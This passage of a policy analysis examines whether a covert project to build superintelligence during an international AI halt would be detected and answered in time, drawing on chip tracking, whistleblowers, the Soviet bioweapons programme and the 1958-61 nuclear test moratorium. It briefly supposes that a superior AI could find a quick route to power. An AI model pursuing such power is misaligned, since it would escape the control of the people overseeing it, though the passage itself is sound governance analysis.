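These views differ on how much a superior AI could achieve with few chips and no new industry. Bostrom and Kokotajlo, in his early writing, expect a more intelligent AI to find some quick way to power. If they are right, a halt lasting a decade or two could give a covert project enough time to gain a decisive lead. Fearon expects missing information, untestable plans and slow human organisations to limit any AI, however clever. On that view, the project would have to build weapons and factories before it could dominate anyone, and other countries could see it doing so.

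## Whether cheating would be found and answered in time

Rivals can't overtake or stop a covert project until they know about it, and then they need time to act. If the project starts level with a halted frontier, the time it spends in front is a sum:

time in front = time to detect + time to decide + time to restart and catch up

The covert project in the Plan A story moves at a fourteenth of racing speed. If inspectors took five years to find it and governments argued for six months over a response, a leading laboratory with 30 times the project's compute might then need another six months to rebuild its teams and return to full speed. By then the project would have worked for six years and be about five months of racing progress ahead. The laboratory would close that gap in five and a half months, so the project would have led for almost six and a half years.

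An extra year of concealment adds only 26 days of racing progress to the lead of a project this slow. The bigger danger is that the project finishes first. It needs 14 years to do the final year of racing work before superintelligence, which the laboratory can do in one. Others therefore have 13 years to find the project, decide how to respond and restart development. They would have five years if the project had 1.5 million H100e, and about one year if it had 6 million. If deciding and restarting took a year, the larger project would leave them no time to find it.

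### What inspectors could establish

Nobody has tried to verify a restraint deal, so the evidence on detection is mostly expert judgement about methods. Scher lists 28 methods for checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of monitored chips, and three at stopping the spread of models, data and methods. Scher ranks them informally by cost and benefit but does not estimate how likely they are to succeed.

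Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to detect covert projects. A deal could reward informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Signatories could also promise asylum to an informant's family. Intelligence agencies could look for suspicious hiring and chip rentals. A deal could protect their work as arms-control treaties from SALT I onward have, by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring.

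The table compares the main methods. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Method | What it can establish | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | That a hidden project exists, and perhaps who runs it | Firmly, if an insider brings evidence |
| Intelligence gathering | That someone is hiring, buying or building suspiciously | Usually enough for suspicion, sometimes for proof |
| Interviews and lie detectors | That a person or site deserves a closer look | Weakly |
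| Short-notice inspections | What is at a named site | Firmly, for that site and that day |
| Auditors and automated code review | That a declared company is keeping the rules | Fairly firmly, but only for declared companies |
| Review of training on monitored chips | That the largest clusters are not using secretly developed methods | Firmly, if the review covers all of them |
| Tests of AI models | That a model has improved more than the rules should allow | Weakly, and only with access to the model |

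Some of these methods are unproven. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but none has ever done so. Scientists have not shown that polygraphs screen people reliably, though the CIA requires them for all its staff. Scher thinks even a weak signal could help by prompting an investigation.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI does the research and inspectors have only chips left to look for.

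*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for hidden buildings. The supply chain is easy to watch because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras if governments let them in. Most of the more technical methods need years of research first. One of the quicker ones, a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside a chip and checks what the chip is doing, might take less than two years to design and test. *Introducing Plan A* gives a similar estimate of one to two years for the technology to monitor declared data centres.

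The cost looks manageable. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. But the remaining 1 percent of the 200 million H100e in the Plan A story would be 2 million, four times the 500,000 its covert project has. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000, inspectors would have to account for 99.75 percent of the total, or 99.9975 percent if the total grew a hundredfold. Tracking new chips from the factory makes this easier than it sounds, because most of the uncertainty would concern chips made before the deal.

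Hardly anyone has published odds of detection. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project a 10 percent chance of reaching TED-AI undetected before 2040, but that estimate depends on the project's speed as well as its secrecy. The team thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with computing power equivalent to 500,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found only a quarter of the compute smuggled into China, but those investigators had no right to inspect anything.

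In Gan's model, just enough monitoring to deter cheating at the start of a pause catches 32 percent of cheats within 12 months. If the chance of detection stayed the same each month, the same effort would catch 98 percent of projects within ten years. This favours deals that keep hidden stocks small, because they slow a covert project and so give inspectors many more chances to find it. But the assumption of a constant chance is generous, because a project that has survived five years of inspections may be one that the inspectors' methods cannot find.

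### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest known violation of an arms-control treaty is a reason to doubt rates that high. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them but provides for no inspections. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Estimates of the programme's peak staff range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000, depending on which institutes one counts.

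According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012), the expanded Soviet programme had been running for about 16 years before convincing evidence of its scale reached the West. Western governments had suspicions early on. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American officials publicly asked about the outbreak the next year, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists disagreed about which account to believe. The convincing evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

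Deciding how to respond took longer still. The American and British governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev's government in 1990, when they wanted its cooperation on many other issues. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme and ordered it ended in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States never restarted its own offensive programme.

The programme's results were modest for its size. Its scientists made some disease agents harder to treat, and the state kept factories ready for wartime production, but few of the newer designs became finished weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) attributes this partly to secrecy, which kept teams from sharing practical know-how. The Soviet lead also seems to have brought no political gain, because a secret weapon can't frighten other states and Western nuclear forces still deterred an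 attack.

The second half of this story applies poorly to AI because a covert AI lead might compound, which neither the Soviet lead nor the American atomic monopoly could do.

The 16 years of concealment are more relevant, because they suggest how far whistleblowers can be relied on to reveal a project. If the Soviet programme employed 30,000 people on average, it produced one decisive defector in 480,000 person-years. At that rate, a hidden AI project with 1,000 staff would run for an average of 480 years before producing one. This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because most of the Soviet staff knew only a small part of the programme and could not leave the country, and nobody was offering them a share of a fine. But a project whose research was done mainly by AI systems would have few people who could inform on it.

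The next table shows how much the detection rate matters. It assumes that the frontier has halted, that the two sides start level, and that deciding and restarting together take one year. The Soviet rate is one conclusive finding in 16 years.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Years available to find it | Found in time at Gan's rate | Found in time at the Soviet rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 12 | 99% | 53% |
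| 1.5 million | 4 | 78% | 22% |
| 2.8 million | 1.7 | 48% | 10% |
| 6 million | Almost none | About 1% | Under 1% |

The odds of detecting the larger stocks are probably higher than the table suggests, because large projects are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100e draw 10 megawatts. At that rate, 500,000 would draw about 500 megawatts and 6 million would draw 6 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. A restraint deal would also include inspections, which the biological convention lacked. Even so, the Soviet case is a reason not to treat detection within a decade as certain.

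### The moratorium on nuclear tests

The best evidence on how fast the honest side could restart comes from the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Ogle (1985), a scientist who helped command the American tests in the Pacific, gives a first-hand history of it in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*.

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year while the two sides negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to a moratorium. Neither country tested from early November 1958 until 1 September 1961, however, when the Soviet Union began a series of 45 explosions in 65 days. Fourteen of them exceeded a megaton, and one is still the largest bomb ever detonated.

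The explosions were easy to detect, but the preparations for them had not been. The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of a televised address by President Kennedy, says the Soviets had prepared in secret for many months. Only weeks before the first shot, a panel of scientists had told Kennedy that it had no evidence on whether the Soviets were testing secretly, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing. The panel had been looking for hidden tests while the Soviets were preparing to test openly. There had been a hint at the end of July, when Khrushchev told an American envoy that Soviet scientists were pressing to test a 100-megaton bomb.

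| American response | Date | Time since the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy authorises underground tests | 5 September 1961 | 4 days |
| First underground test | 15 September 1961 | 2 weeks |
| Kennedy announces preparations for tests in the atmosphere | 2 November 1961 | 2 months |
| Kennedy authorises those tests | 2 March 1962 | 6 months |
| First test in the Pacific | 25 April 1962 | Nearly 8 months |
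| Last high-altitude test of the series | 3 November 1962 | 14 months |

Underground testing resumed quickly because US research in Nevada on nuclear rockets, peaceful uses of explosions and detecting foreign tests had kept crews employed and several sites usable. The editors who finished Ogle's book after his death call this a fortunate accident. Nothing similar had preserved the ability to test in the Pacific, where the government had dismantled most of its equipment and let the staff go. When the high-altitude tests finally went ahead, one succeeded only on its fourth attempt.

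Testing sooner also meant learning less from the tests. Officials told the laboratories that meeting the date of the first underground shot mattered more than the measurements it would yield. John Foster, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought a technically useful series on the Soviet scale would take about a year to prepare.

Contemporaries judged the loss real but limited. The Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, written in January 1962 by scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe, calls the Soviet weapons technology highly sophisticated. Twelve of the tests had yields between 1.5 and 5 megatons, which suggested work on missile warheads. One scientist at Los Alamos, the other American weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviets had closed the gap in weapon design, but he worried more about what they had learned about the effects of high-altitude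 explosions. When the series began, American intelligence had guessed that missile defence was probably the most urgent reason for it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*.

In the March address, Kennedy said that the tests by themselves "did not give the Soviet Union superiority in nuclear power." But they had given Soviet laboratories enough data for two or three years of analysis, and Kennedy feared that another series, with no Western progress in between, might give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. The Soviet total of tests in the megaton range had risen from 16 to 30, compared with 20 American tests before the moratorium. The United States then ran its own series. In February 1963, the Office of the Historian's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee* reported that the latest Soviet gains with weapons below a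 megaton had no major military significance.

The United States had also lost skills by pausing its own tests. Some weapons that the laboratories had certified without testing during the moratorium turned out not to work, and experienced staff had left. The editors of Ogle's book conclude that a nuclear power must keep testing. They were weapons scientists who had long been sceptical of test bans, but the loss of staff is well documented.

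Kennedy concluded that the United States could not keep its laboratories on standby, because good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. The government tried anyway after the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere but underground. It promised the Senate that it would stay ready to resume the banned tests, and it maintained aircraft and crews and ran exercises for that purpose. Funding dwindled as a return to such tests began to look unlikely, and the programme ended in 1975.

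This suggests that how quickly AI development could restart would depend on what lawful developers had been doing. Under Plan A they would still be building frontier models, so they could speed up within weeks, much as the Nevada crews did. Under a long halt on research, the teams would disperse. If data centres kept serving old models during the halt, working chips and the people who run them would still be available, but researchers who know how to design and train a new model would be harder to replace.

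If the lawful side took eight months to restart, as in the Pacific, it would lose only 17 days of racing progress to the story's covert project. It would lose four months to a project moving at half of racing speed. The larger difference from 1961 is that seismographs around the world detect a nuclear explosion on the day it happens, while a training run produces no such signal.

### Ways to answer a violation

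The great advantage of restarting development in response to cheating is that the honest side needs to know only that someone is cheating, not where. But a restart also revives the race the deal was meant to prevent, and, as Gan's model shows, a government that fears the race enough may not carry out its threat to rejoin it.

Sanctions would keep the deal in force among the other members, but they work slowly, and a covert project already has its chips. An embargo could stop it from replacing chips that fail, which would matter over ten years but hardly at all over one. Sanctions are probably more useful as a threat, while a government is still weighing what it would lose by cheating.

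Sabotage is quicker, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of it already deters any state from bidding for dominance through AI. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence could spy on the project, disrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack its data centres. The paper recommends that governments make these steps explicit, so that nobody misreads them, and build data centres away from cities.

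By the AI Futures Project's rule, destroying half of a covert project's chips would make it 1.7 times slower, and destroying 90% would make it six times slower. With 90% destroyed, the story's project would move at about 1/84 of racing speed and pose little threat for decades. Sabotage would slow the project without ending everyone else's restraint, so it should appeal to governments that fear AI.

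But a saboteur has to find the site, and a covert project's site is hidden. MAIM was designed for an open race with huge, visible data centres, where the difficulty is knowing how close a rival has come. An attack also can't remove methods that the team has already learned, or every copy of its models. Sabotage carries risks that a restart does not. A government could strike the wrong building on poor intelligence, or start a war with a nuclear power over a project that would have taken another ten years to matter.

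Any of these responses requires leaders to accept the evidence and act on it. Kennedy responded in four days because the Soviet government had announced its tests and everyone could detect them. The Soviet biological weapons programme produced ambiguous evidence for a decade, and after Pasechnik's defection removed the doubt, Western governments chose quiet diplomacy. Evidence of a covert AI project would probably be ambiguous, more like the anthrax outbreak than a 50-megaton explosion. Signatories could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on what counts as proof and how they would respond to it.

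### How long the deal would last

A covert project needs everyone else to stay restrained until it finishes, but the deal may not last that long. The AI Futures Project puts the risk of breakdown or serious decline at 50 percent over ten years. If that risk is the same every year, it comes to 6.7 percent a year, and the deal has about a 41 percent chance of lasting 13 years.

If the frontier had halted, the story's project would need others to wait thirteen years. At the Soviet rate of detection, it has a 47 percent chance of going undetected for that long. Multiplying this by the chance that the deal lasts as long gives the project about a 19 percent chance of winning. At Gan's rate, that chance is under half a percent. The two risks are not independent, since a failing deal may lose its inspectors before it loses its limits, which would greatly help a cheater.

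If the deal collapses outright, a slow project usually loses its chance to finish first. Suppose the collapse comes after ten years. By then the project has done the equivalent of 8.6 months of work at racing speed and needs almost four more years to finish alone, while a laboratory that restarts from the halted frontier at racing speed needs one year.

Once the deal ends, however, the project's government can hand the secret methods and models to its whole national industry, much as the Soviet Union turned hidden preparations into an open series of tests. Only 3.4 months of racing work would remain. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute, roughly China's position before the deal in Plan A's figures, would need about 21 months to finish that work and would still come second. A country with as much compute as its rival would finish in three and a half months, more than eight months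 ahead of its rival.
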